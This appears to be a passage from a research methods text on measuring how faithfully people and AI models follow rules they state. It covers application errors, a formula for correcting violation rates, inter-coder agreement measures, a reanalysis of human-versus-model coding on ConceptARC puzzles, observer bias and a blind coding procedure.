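When researchers supply a rule themselves, they know exactly what it predicts and can measure application errors without having to interpret a free-text statement. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017) describes experiments by Hahn and colleagues in which people learned a rule for recognising a kind of figure. The figure had to have an upside-down triangle at the sides, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. Participants saw 12 examples three times each and then judged 96 new figures. They made errors on 5 to 9 percent of the new figures, even though the rule had no exceptions.

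People also responded faster to figures that followed the rule if those figures resembled the examples in features that the rule didn't mention. This happened even when the researchers told people after each answer whether it was right. So familiarity affects how people apply rules, even if it rarely changes their answers. Nemitz and colleagues recorded how long each colour judgement took, and those times might show whether familiar colours influenced people in ways that their answers don't reveal.

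Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, planted artificial rules in a medical task for *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. For example, the instructions said to classify any note mentioning "saffron" as an emergency, and a note containing that word might describe mild sunburn. The 300 cases covered rules with one code word, rules that required any one of two or three words, rules that required both of two words, and notes with misleading lookalikes.

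The six models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the rules in 84 to 96 percent of cases. Five were decision models, and the sixth was an ordinary language model restricted to a single-token answer. The two smallest models often failed. One of them, Laya-421M, almost never followed the rules, although it was the most accurate model on a separate test of whether one sentence follows from another. A model's ability to apply a given rule therefore has to be checked directly, even if the model is generally accurate.

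The answer format also mattered. When a rule required two code words, Together AI's Tev1-4B followed it in 48 percent of cases when choosing from a list of categories and in 100 percent when answering a yes-or-no question. The notes and the rule's logic were the same in both formats, so failure in one doesn't mean the model can't combine two conditions. Researchers measuring application errors should use the same response format as in the main experiment.

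Some apparent errors depended on how the rule was read. Models usually handled unrelated decoy words correctly, but when the code word was "velvet", they often reacted to "velvetwood". Delaunay counted this as an error, but it is defensible if "mentions the code word anywhere" includes parts of longer words.

Early research suggested that models were much worse at applying rules than at stating them. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, asked GPT-4 to work out rules from examples, then applied each rule to new cases both with a program and with GPT-4 itself. In one task, the rules translated commands in invented words into sequences of outputs. The program completely solved more than 80 percent of the problem sets using GPT-4's rules, but GPT-4 solved almost none using the same rules.

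More recent results point the other way, at least for short rules. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making "+" mean multiplication. Qwen2.5-72B got 81.7 percent of answers right when told the new rule without examples, but only 51.3 percent when it had to infer the rule from 512 examples. Better models aren't the only reason for the reversal, because the tasks also differ from those of 2023. Changing the meaning of a symbol takes fewer steps than translating a long command.

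O'Brien and colleagues also used another model to translate models' explanations of their answers into programs. For GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-72B, the program reproduced the model's answer in 92 to 99 percent of the cases tested. Application and translation errors together therefore accounted for at most 8 percent of these cases. The models gave these explanations with their answers, so this is an easier test than predicting new responses from a rule stated in advance.

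Applying a rule remains harder when it takes many steps. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, had to say whether all the numbers in a list were positive. The instructions told it to start from "true", read from left to right and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. These instructions helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy fell sharply as the lists grew.

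*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) gives an example of a model stopping too soon. An imaginary fox starts with seven objects called ashen frosts. Being in a certain garden makes it starve, starving makes it lose three other objects, and each of those losses makes it lose two frosts. The answer is 7 − 3 × 2 = 1, but the model applied only the rule about the starting number and answered 7. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *HERO'S JOURNEY* that models had more trouble with a text-game task when they had to carry it out over many steps, beyond the difficulty of working out the hidden rules.

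An error rate from one task therefore can't serve as a general figure for people or for models. A researcher needs to measure the rate for each group, with rules of similar length and on similar items.

### Correcting the violation rate

If each item has only two possible responses, a researcher can allow for application errors and estimate how many violations are genuine. Let v be the observed violation rate, e the probability that a speaker gives the response they did not intend, and g the share of items that are genuine violations, where the speaker intended a response that the rule doesn't predict.

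An observed violation can come about in two ways. The speaker may aim to depart from the rule and succeed, which has probability g(1 − e), or aim to follow it and fail, which has probability (1 − g)e. Therefore:

v = g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e

Solving for g gives:

g = (v − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

The denominator is needed because errors also make some genuine violations look like compliance. A speaker who intends to break the rule by pressing "red" but presses "white" by mistake appears to have followed it.

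For the participant who said "most", v is 3/13, or about 0.23. If e is 0.08, within the range Hahn and colleagues found, then g = (0.23 − 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.16), or about 0.18. The faithfulness rate rises from 77 to 82 percent.

The formula assumes that errors are equally likely on every item, and equally likely whether or not the speaker is aiming to follow the rule. Either assumption may be wrong. For example, people rarely misjudge a completely red drawing but may often misjudge one that is half red. With enough data, the researcher can estimate e separately for each level of red and apply the formula at each level. If e is close to one half, the formula is useless because the response provides almost no evidence of what the speaker was aiming for.

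The formula also treats errors as random, but the participant's three violations don't look random. With e at 0.08, someone always trying to follow the rule would make three or more errors in thirteen drawings about 8 percent of the time, which is unusual but possible. But three errors placed at random among the thirteen drawings would fall on exactly those at 30, 40 and 50 percent only once in 286 times. A steady overestimate or a lower cut-off explains the violations much better. The formula can't distinguish between these two explanations, but the participant's own estimates of how red the drawings were could.

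Thirteen items are in any case too few for such a small adjustment. The standard error of v, which measures how much v would typically vary from sample to sample, is about 0.12, more than twice the size of the correction. With 1,000 items, the standard error would be about 0.013, and the correction would be worth making.

The correction matters most when violations are rare. Suppose a person and a model are both scored as violating their rules on 10 percent of items. If the person's error rate is 8 percent and the model's is 2 percent, their genuine violation rates are about 2 and 8 percent respectively. Using the person's error rate for both would hide this difference. Correcting only the person's score would create a false difference if the model made just as many errors. The researcher should measure the error rate e in both groups and publish the uncorrected rate v alongside the genuine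 rate g, because errors also affect anyone who uses a stated rule to predict behaviour.

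## Agreement between human coders

Correcting a violation rate for the speaker's errors doesn't correct it for the coder's. Researchers usually check coders by having two or more people code the same material independently and measuring how often they agree. High agreement is more or less reassuring depending on which decision the coders agreed about and how common each answer was.

### Type, prediction and verdict

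A researcher can compare coders on the type of rule (absolute or conditional, say), on its prediction for each item, or on the verdict that a response is or isn't a violation. The loan officer approves people with a stable job unless they have too much debt, and in the worked example approved all eight applicants except the nurse and the unemployed cook. Three coders might all class this as a conditional rule and still apply it differently:

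- Ana requires a year in the job and repayments of no more than 40 percent of income.
- Ben accepts any permanent contract and repayments of up to 50 percent.
- Carla reads the rule literally, so she predicts a response only for the teacher and the nurse.

| Compared with Ana | Same type of rule | Same prediction | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Yes | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Carla | Yes | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

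Ana finds two violations and Ben finds none, although they agree completely about the type of rule. Carla agrees with Ana on only three of the eight predictions but on six of the eight verdicts, because an item without a prediction can't be scored as a violation. If the officer had followed Ana's version of the rule exactly, Ana and Carla would have agreed on all eight verdicts but still on only three predictions. Agreement on verdicts therefore depends partly on how the speaker behaved, so it is better to measure agreement on the predictions.

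Coders can also disagree about a rule's type but agree about everything else. This could have happened in Mittal's audit, where absolute and conditional rules both predicted refusal.

The hardest decision may be whether a rule covers an item at all. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) cites a warning by Krippendorff and Craggs that coders are much less reliable at recognising whether a variable applies than at choosing among its values. Ana and Carla disagree only about whether a rule covers an item, and when both make a prediction, they make the same one.

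The same people labelling the same texts can agree much more on one kind of label than on another. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (2018), annotators labelled school science questions by the knowledge and the reasoning needed to answer them. They agreed far better about knowledge than about reasoning, for which the paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of −0.683. The exact figure is doubtful, since the standard formula can't go below −0.5 with three or more annotators per question, but the paper clearly shows that agreement on reasoning was poor.

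### Three measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of items to which two coders give the same code. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one code is much more common than the others.

*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned codes at random, in the same proportions as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement equals pₑ.

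*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) defines it as:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if codes were drawn at random from the pooled codes of all coders. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It also works with any number of coders and with missing data.

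Alpha's tolerance of missing values can cause trouble with stated rules. If a researcher enters "undetermined" as a missing value, alpha excludes every item for which only one of two coders made a prediction. Ana and Carla would then appear to agree perfectly, so "undetermined" has to be a separate code.

There is no standard threshold for acceptable agreement between coders. According to Baden and colleagues, Krippendorff recommended an alpha above 0.8, many researchers settle for 0.67, and some accept a kappa as low as 0.4.

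### When violations are rare

Suppose Ana and Ben judge 100 responses by another speaker, most of which follow the rule.

| | Ben: compliant | Ben: violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: compliant** | 90 | 4 |
| **Ana: violation** | 4 | 2 |

The two coders agree on 92 of 100 responses, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.92. Each codes 94 responses as compliant and 6 as violations, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. For alpha, the 200 codes include 12 violations, so expected disagreement (Dₑ) is 2 × 12 × 188 ÷ (200 × 199), or 0.113. Observed disagreement (Dₒ) is 0.08, so alpha is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.113, which is also 0.29.

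Both coders would report a faithfulness rate of 94 percent, but they agree on only two of the six violations each one marked. The rate is 98 percent if the researcher counts only violations that both coders marked, and 90 percent if she counts those that either marked. Someone who wants only a rough overall rate might accept this disagreement, but it is a problem for studying what the violations have in common, because only one coder marked eight of the ten candidates.

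Many researchers think that kappa is unfair in cases like this. If the coders had agreed on 46 violations and 46 compliant responses and split the other eight as before, they would still agree on 92 percent of items, but kappa would be 0.84. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) gives a medical example with the same pattern. In each of two invented tables, modelled on a real study, two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 pairs of X-rays. Kappa is 0.45 when about 80 percent of the patients seem to be getting worse and 0.63 when 37 percent do.

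According to the paper, this is because kappa measures error relative to the variation in the sample. A scale that is off by half a kilogram is good enough for telling adults apart by weight but poor for newborn babies. Likewise, a few disagreements matter little when there are dozens of violations to find but a lot when there are six.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that the fault lies in how kappa estimates chance. Kappa treats all of the coding as if it could have been random, whereas real coders guess only when they are unsure. Gwet's alternative, AC1, estimates chance agreement in two steps. A guess between two categories produces agreement half the time. The share of items on which somebody guesses is unknown, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the coders put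 in one of the categories. This is 1 when the codes are evenly split and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Multiplying the two gives:

pₑ = 2p(1 − p)

For Ana and Ben, p is 0.06 and pₑ is 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113), or 0.91. Agreement on the same 100 pairs of judgements therefore looks poor when measured by kappa and excellent when measured by AC1.

The best experimental evidence favours Gwet's AC1. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (2022), Zhao, Feng and colleagues had over 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. They knew the right answers, so they could estimate how much agreement came from guessing and subtract it to get a "true" reliability. They assembled the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each. In sessions where 99 percent of the items belonged to one category, true reliability averaged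 0.56. AC1 averaged 0.62, while kappa and alpha averaged about 0.04. True reliability depended heavily on how hard the bars were to tell apart, but hardly at all on how unevenly the categories were distributed.

But people who misjudged the bars were guessing between two that looked alike, whereas coders of stated rules disagree because they understand the words differently, as Ana and Ben do with "stable job". The true reliability in the experiment also counts every item equally, so in the most uneven sessions it mostly reflects the common category, while a researcher looking for violations cares about the rare one.

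In Gwet's own example, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both see it in 118 people, and they disagree about the other seven. They agree 94 percent of the time, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly negative, which Gwet considers absurd. AC1 for the same data is 0.94, even though the raters never agreed that anyone lacked the trait. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise found that AC1 stays very close to percent agreement when raters agree on only one category.

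A simpler solution is to report agreement on each category separately, as de Vet and colleagues recommend. If both coders see a violation in *a* items and only one does in *b* + *c* items, then:

agreement on violations = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

This is the chance that one coder reports a violation when the other does. The table compares the measures for four pairs of coders, each judging 100 items.

| Pair of coders | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on violations |
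|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Each finds six violations and they share four | 96% | 0.65 | 0.95 | 67% |
| One finds six violations, the other marks everything compliant | 94% | 0 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Each finds 50 violations and they share 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |

A coder who never looks for violations agrees more with a careful colleague than Ana does with Ben, on both percent agreement and AC1. Kappa and agreement on violations reveal this failure. Ana and Ben's low kappa is therefore mostly deserved when the purpose is to score broken rules, but kappa is unstable with so few violations. If they agreed on two more, it would rise from 0.29 to 0.65. Publishing the full two-by-two table lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against judging AC1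 by the thresholds used for kappa, because the two scales aren't comparable.

### Coding rules for the ConceptARC puzzles

Beger and colleagues' study of grid puzzles compares people with models and depends heavily on human coding. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". The puzzles have the same format as those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, but the solver states the rule as well as producing the new grid.

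The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They received the grids either as numbers standing for colours or as images. The human answers came from the experiments behind *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), in which people worked from images. Those experiments recorded people's rules only for puzzles they solved correctly.

The coders compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended and put it in one of three classes. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects.

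- A *correct-intended* rule captures the designers' idea. One person wrote to "remove the top object and the bottom object only".
- A *correct-unintended* rule fits the examples in some other way. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number standing for each colour, and removed the first two.
- An *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the examples. o3 proposed removing every shape of the smallest size.

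One member of the team classified each rule and another reviewed it, and the team discussed doubtful cases until they reached a consensus. To test reliability, four annotators independently classified 192 rules. The sample included one rule from each model and one from a person for each of 48 test grids. Agreement averaged 84.8 percent across the six pairs of annotators, and kappa averaged 0.70.

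The overall agreement is respectable for a task that requires so much judgement, but it is an average across four kinds of speaker. Artstein cautions that a single overall coefficient can hide variation between items and between annotators. If agreement was lower on people's rules than on models' rules, the average would hide this, even though the comparison relies most on people's rules.

Beger and colleagues report that about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's correct answers. These percentages are not directly comparable because the coders could not classify some of the human rules, which were missing, irrelevant or too unclear. The table gives the percentages under three treatments of the unclassified rules. The models had number grids, a medium reasoning budget and access to Python.

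| Solver | Unclassified | As reported | Classified rules only | Unclassified rules counted against the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.8% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 19.7% |
| o3 | 0% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 27.6% | 27.6% | 27.6% |

The reported 7.3 percent in effect counts every unclassified human rule as intended. Counting them all as unintended or incorrect raises the figure to 26.1 percent, almost the same as o3's and well above Claude's. The paper's appendix lists 2,212 intended, 122 unintended and 122 incorrect human rules, but these counts don't quite match its percentages. By these counts, 9.9 percent of the classified rules are unintended or incorrect, and the upper bound is about 27 percent.

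The true figure is very unlikely to be as high as the upper bound, because these people had solved the puzzle, and someone who left the box blank may have understood it perfectly. For people to do as badly as Claude, about 60 percent of the unclassified rules would have to be unintended or incorrect, compared with 9 percent of the classified ones. So people probably relied on the intended ideas more often than the models did, but the size of the gap is much less certain than "7 against 27" makes it look.

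People also saw pictures while the models received numbers, and nobody looking at a picture would sort shapes by the numbers that stand for their colours. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they were given the numbers. When o3 received images instead, 30 percent of its correct answers still relied on an unintended or incorrect rule, so the number format alone doesn't seem to explain its result.

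With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid.

| Model, given images | Correct-intended rule | Correct grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |

Scoring only the grids would underestimate what the models had worked out. Many of the failures look like application errors, such as a wrong grid size or a slightly misplaced object. The coders found a visual error of this sort in 49 percent of o3's solutions and 77 percent of Gemini's.

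The coders also judged whether each grid followed from the model's own stated rule, and decided that it did in 97.4 percent of o3's solutions to the image puzzles. They do not seem to have read "followed" strictly. In about 94 of the 480 puzzles, o3 stated the intended rule but produced a wrong grid, yet the coders' figure allows for at most 12 grids that didn't follow the stated rule. The figure leaves out grids in an invalid format, but those were a small share of the errors, so the coders must have accepted many grids with perceptual mistakes that a program applying the same rules would have scored as violations.

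The agreement study didn't test that reading, which may still be sensible. The kappa of 0.70 measures only how well the four annotators agreed on rule types. One team member judged whether grids matched rules, and the group discussed ambiguous cases.

Even a partial check of agreement between coders is better than none. *ARCANA* (2026), another puzzle benchmark, scored people's answers and their stated analogies separately, and had a category for people who expressed the intended rule but got one or two cells wrong. Its set-up ruled out any analysis of agreement between raters, which the paper acknowledges may have introduced subjective bias.

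### Why coders can agree and be wrong

Coders can agree because they share a mistaken assumption. If a codebook defines "most" as 30 percent or more, coders who follow it will all make the same predictions for "when most of it is red" and misrepresent what the speaker meant. Coders may also agree because they have all seen the responses and used them to arrive at the same reading.

The coders in the ConceptARC study shared an assumption about what counts as an abstract idea. For a puzzle about the inside and outside of shapes, Gemini's rule was to change a magenta cell to black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues present this as a shortcut that substitutes connections between cells for containment. Someone could reasonably reply that, on a grid, "outside" means connected to the edge. Adding annotators with the same training might raise kappa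 above 0.70 without settling which view is right.

Researchers can test a label by checking its predictions. If a rule is only a shortcut, it should fail on new puzzles where the shortcut and the concept give different answers. For a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This gives the right answer for every example and test in that puzzle, but a partly covered shape can easily fill a larger share of its rectangle than the shape on top of it. A researcher could draw such a case and see what Claude does. With an ordinary stated rule, researchers can often show the coded predictions to the speaker and ask whether they match what the speaker meant, provided that all the responses are already in.

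### Recording ambiguity

Researchers often respond to low agreement by tightening the codebook. Sometimes that is right because the instructions were unclear, but it can also make the rule more precise than the speaker's words. Suppose coders disagree about "when a good amount of it is red", and the researcher rules that a good amount means at least 40 percent. The coders will now agree on all thirteen drawings, and coverage will rise from 54 to 100 percent. They will also agree that the participant broke the rule by calling a drawing red when 30 percent of it was. The codebook produced that violation, since the participant never mentioned 40 percent.

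Baden and colleagues argue that this increases reliability but reduces validity. In their view, some disagreement is *valid*, meaning that it reflects a real property of the text, and it has three sources. A text may contain too little information to settle its meaning, as with "a good amount". It may support several meanings at once, as jokes and slogans often do. Or its meaning may be clear but fit the coding categories in more than one way. For example, coders could record a tweet predicting that Donald Trump "will likely not win" as a likely defeat or an unlikely victory. For stated rules, comparing predictions instead of labels removes most disagreements of this last kind. "I rarely approve" and "I usually decline" may get different labels, but they lead to the same predictions about a loan officer who can only approve or decline.

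Baden and colleagues argue that valid disagreement is replicable, meaning that the same texts divide coders whoever the coders are. This is their answer to the objection that any careless team could excuse its disagreements as valid. A researcher can check by asking five people to code "a good amount" and then asking five others. If both groups split over the drawings from 20 to 60 percent and agree about the rest, the wording is responsible. If the splits fall on different drawings each time, the coders are probably making mistakes. If one person always differs from the rest, that person is reading the rule unusually. Since this check takes many coders per rule, they suggest having two people code most of the material and a larger number code a smaller share.

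They also propose adjusting agreement scores so that valid disagreement no longer counts as error. This is a reasonable supplement, but the unadjusted score should appear next to the adjusted one, because the adjustment depends on the researcher's estimate of how much disagreement was valid.

Discussion between coders is still useful for correcting oversights. If Ben missed the word "unless", he will say so when Ana points it out, and the correction improves the data. But if both have read the sentence carefully and can defend different cut-offs for "too much debt", arguing until one gives in produces a code that only reflects who was more persistent. They should instead code the driver with repayments of 45 percent as undetermined and keep both predictions. Discussion usually raises agreement, so the published agreement figure should be the one calculated beforehand.

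## Coders who have seen the behaviour

*Contamination* occurs when knowledge of the behaviour influences how a coder reads the rule. It can happen to an honest coder, because a vague rule has several acceptable readings and a coder who knows the responses can easily come to find one more natural than the others. Two coders who have both seen the responses may agree because each has settled on the reading that fits what they saw.

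### How much room a vague rule leaves

The words "when a good amount of it is red" clearly predict "white" up to 10 percent and "red" from 70 percent. With the thirteen drawings, a coder who wants a single cut-off can defend any of seven options in between. The participant began to answer "red" at 30 percent.

| Coder predicts "red" from | Violations | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 92% |
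| 30% | 0 | 100% |
| 40% | 1 | 92% |
| 50% | 2 | 85% |
| 55% | 3 | 77% |
| 60% | 4 | 69% |
| 70% | 5 | 62% |

A coder who picked one of the seven cut-offs at random would report a score of 82 percent on average. A coder who has seen the answers and trusts the participant can argue for the 30 percent cut-off and report 100 percent. Another, who expects people to break their own rules, can argue for the 70 percent cut-off and report 62 percent. As long as coders choose one of the seven, seeing the answers can change the score by at most 38 points. The rule "Only when more than half of it is red" has just one acceptable reading, so an honest coder would report the same score with or without seeing the answers.

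A coder can also change which items count. Reading "when most of it is red" literally removes all three of the participant's violations. A codebook can prescribe that reading for every speaker, but a coder who adopts it for one speaker after seeing the answers is fitting the rule to the behaviour. The colour-naming study did this openly when it refitted people's thresholds.

### Readers who prefer one outcome

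Lawyers face a similar problem with ambiguous statutes. In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) gave more than 1,500 law students ambiguous statutes and the facts of real cases. One statute lengthens the sentence of anyone who "uses" a gun in a drug offence, and the defendant had offered to trade a gun for cocaine. The students said which outcome they preferred as policy, then tried to set that preference aside and interpret the text. Their readings still tended to follow their preferences. This tendency was weaker when the researchers asked how ordinary readers would understand the statute, instead of what the students thought it meant or what its drafters intended.

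The survey measured preferences without assigning them, so some students may have preferred an outcome because of how they read the text. Katz, a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, tested the effect of sympathy experimentally, with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. Sympathy for one side biased their decisions, but less when they were told to follow the law's plain meaning than when they considered the legislature's intention or policy. The two studies differ on how much focusing on the text helps, but in both, asking about intentions left readers open to bias. This is another reason to base a charitable reading on what a sensible listener would expect rather than on what the speaker "really meant".

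The direction of the bias depends on what the observer expects. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* describes a 1960s experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and colleagues gave students rats to train. They told some students that their rats had been bred to learn well and others that theirs had been bred to learn badly. All the rats came from the same colony, but the supposedly bright ones performed better. The students may have handled the two groups differently. A coder can't change responses that are already on file, but one who expects people to follow their rules and models to break them could still produce scores that fit that expectation by reading equally vague rules differently.

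### Blinded and unblinded assessors

Medical trials provide the best measurements of this kind of bias, because some of them have two assessors judge the same patients. One assessor knows which treatment each patient received and the other, who is "blinded", does not. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. The researchers calculated each trial's odds ratio (the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment, divided by the odds without it) once from each assessor's records, and compared the two:

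ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessor ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessor

A value below 1 means the unblinded assessor saw more benefit. The average was 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36 percent on average.

Very few judgements caused this bias, and in the typical trial, reclassifying 3 percent of the patients would have removed it. In the trials with data on agreement, the two assessors typically agreed on 78 percent of patients, so fairly high agreement between coders doesn't rule out contamination. Unblinded assessors also recorded fewer failures than blinded ones in both groups, 35 percent fewer among patients who had the new treatment and 18 percent fewer among the rest. Coders who compare people with models could similarly be lenient to both but more lenient to one, which would look like a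 real difference between people and models.

The bias was larger for clearly subjective outcomes (ratio 0.55) than for moderately subjective ones (ratio 0.93). This fits the idea that vagueness allows more bias, but the trend across trials was not statistically significant.

Two later reviews used the same design. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 68 percent, although the interval runs from 14 to 230 percent. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) found an exaggeration of 27 percent in seven trials that compared a new treatment with a standard control. Four other trials compared a new oral form of a drug with the intravenous form for an eye infection. In these, the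 bias apparently favoured the older form, with a ratio of 1.33 and an interval of 0.98 to 1.82, which just includes no bias.

Biologists have found a similar difference between studies. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not. The effects reported by the non-blind experiments were about 27 percent larger on average, and were larger in 53 of the pairs. Because different teams ran the two experiments in each pair, something other than blinding may explain part of the gap.

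Some comparisons find no bias. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared trials with and without blinded assessors. Across 46 meta-analyses of subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01, or practically no difference. In *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings*, raters who expected time out of water to weaken a fish's reflexes scored duplicate clips, some with false information about how long the fish had been out of water. The false information didn't bias their scores.

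The trials that Moustgaard and colleagues compared also differed in other ways, which could hide a bias, so studies in which two assessors see the same patients are more convincing. In a newer synthesis, *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) conclude with high certainty that unblinded assessors overestimate effects on subjective outcomes, with a ratio of 0.69. None of this research involved stated rules, so the percentages don't apply to them, but a researcher can use the same design by giving the same rules to coders who have seen the responses and coders who have not.

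### Correction or influence

Coders often change their minds after seeing an answer they disagree with, and it can be hard to tell whether they have corrected a mistake or just deferred to the other answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually clear record of such changes in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. They studied teams of AI agents with a shared memory that may contain false claims. A separate model used that memory to answer questions, and an automatic rule sorted its answers into five categories: the false value, the true value, both, an abstention or something else.

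To check the rule, one of the researchers labelled 120 answers without seeing the categories it had assigned, and matched it on 63 percent. The researcher then reviewed the 44 disagreements with the rule's categories visible, and the match rose to 84 percent. A second annotator, who worked blind throughout, matched the rule on 81 percent.

The same two people also labelled 120 sentences as asserting a false claim, a true claim or neither, to check a language model's grades for those sentences. The first annotator reviewed 16 disagreements with the model and changed nine labels, eight of them to match the model's.

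| Agreement between | Answers (automatic rule) | Sentences (model grader) |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, blind, and the rule or grader | 63.3% | 86.7% |
| First annotator, after review, and the rule or grader | 84.2% | 93.3% |
| Second annotator, blind, and the rule or grader | 80.8% | 87.5% |
| First annotator, blind, and second annotator | 80.0% | 95.8% |
| First annotator, after review, and second annotator | 95.8% | 93.3% |

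For the answers, the rise from 63 to 84 percent amounts to 25 labels, and nearly all of it looks like correction. Twenty-four of those labels were for answers that consisted only of the word "unknown", which the first annotator had labelled by what the memory contained instead of what the answer said. Relabelling them as abstentions corrected this misunderstanding. The review also brought the first annotator much closer to the second, who had never seen the rule's categories.

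The sentences show the opposite pattern. The review moved the first annotator towards the model but slightly away from the second annotator, which suggests influence. The evidence is modest because agreement between the two annotators fell by only three sentences.

The second annotator's 81 percent is a better estimate than the 84 percent, which is not an independent check on the rule even for the answers. A review that covers only disagreements can raise agreement but can't lower it, because nobody re-examines wrong labels that match. Li and colleagues also advise readers to rely on the blind figures.

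### A blind coding procedure

A researcher can prevent most contamination by fixing every prediction before anyone compares it with a response.

1. Give each speaker a random code, and store the rules and responses in separate files. Someone who won't do the coding hides names and any remark that reveals particular answers, such as "I said red to the last nine", and keeps the original text.
2. Write the codebook, including the choice of literal or charitable reading, and try it out on rules from speakers outside the study.
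3. Show two coders the question, the setting, the items and the rule, but no responses. Working separately, they record a predicted response or "undetermined" for each item, and note every cut-off or default they supplied.
4. Calculate their agreement, then let them discuss oversights while the responses remain hidden.
5. Freeze the coded rules. One way is to publish a *hash*, a short string calculated from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. Li and colleagues did this with their test set.
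6. Have a program join the coded rules to the responses and calculate the scores.
7. Log every later change, with the old and new predictions, the reason, and whether the person who made it had seen the responses. Report the score before and after the changes.

Hiding information can be simple. Hróbjartsson and colleagues blanked out the relevant results in the published reports of the 21 trials before rating features such as how subjective the outcomes were.

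Coding mistakes, such as a missed "unless", will still turn up after step 6 and should be corrected. The researcher can send the suspect rule to a new coder who hasn't seen the responses, mixed in with rules that raised no suspicion. Rechecking some items that matched also helps, because corrections can then lower a score as well as raise it.

Free-form responses, such as summaries, need an extra step. A coder can list what the rule requires, freeze the list, and have someone else check each response against it. If the ConceptARC researchers had fixed the permitted errors beforehand, readers would know that the grids hadn't influenced how lenient the coders were.

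### What blinding cannot hide

Some material reveals what the researcher is trying to hide. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which X-rays showed the ceramic material used in the new treatment. Similarly, a coder may recognise from a long, polished paragraph with headings that a model wrote the rule. Rewriting all the rules in one style would disguise this, but the rewriter would have to interpret them and might drop a hedge or an exception. Removing only the formatting is safer.

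After coding each rule, coders can then guess whether a person or a model wrote it. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a trial with a similar check, in which assessors guessed who had received the treatment. Their guesses were related to who had actually received it, possibly because participants had accidentally given them clues.

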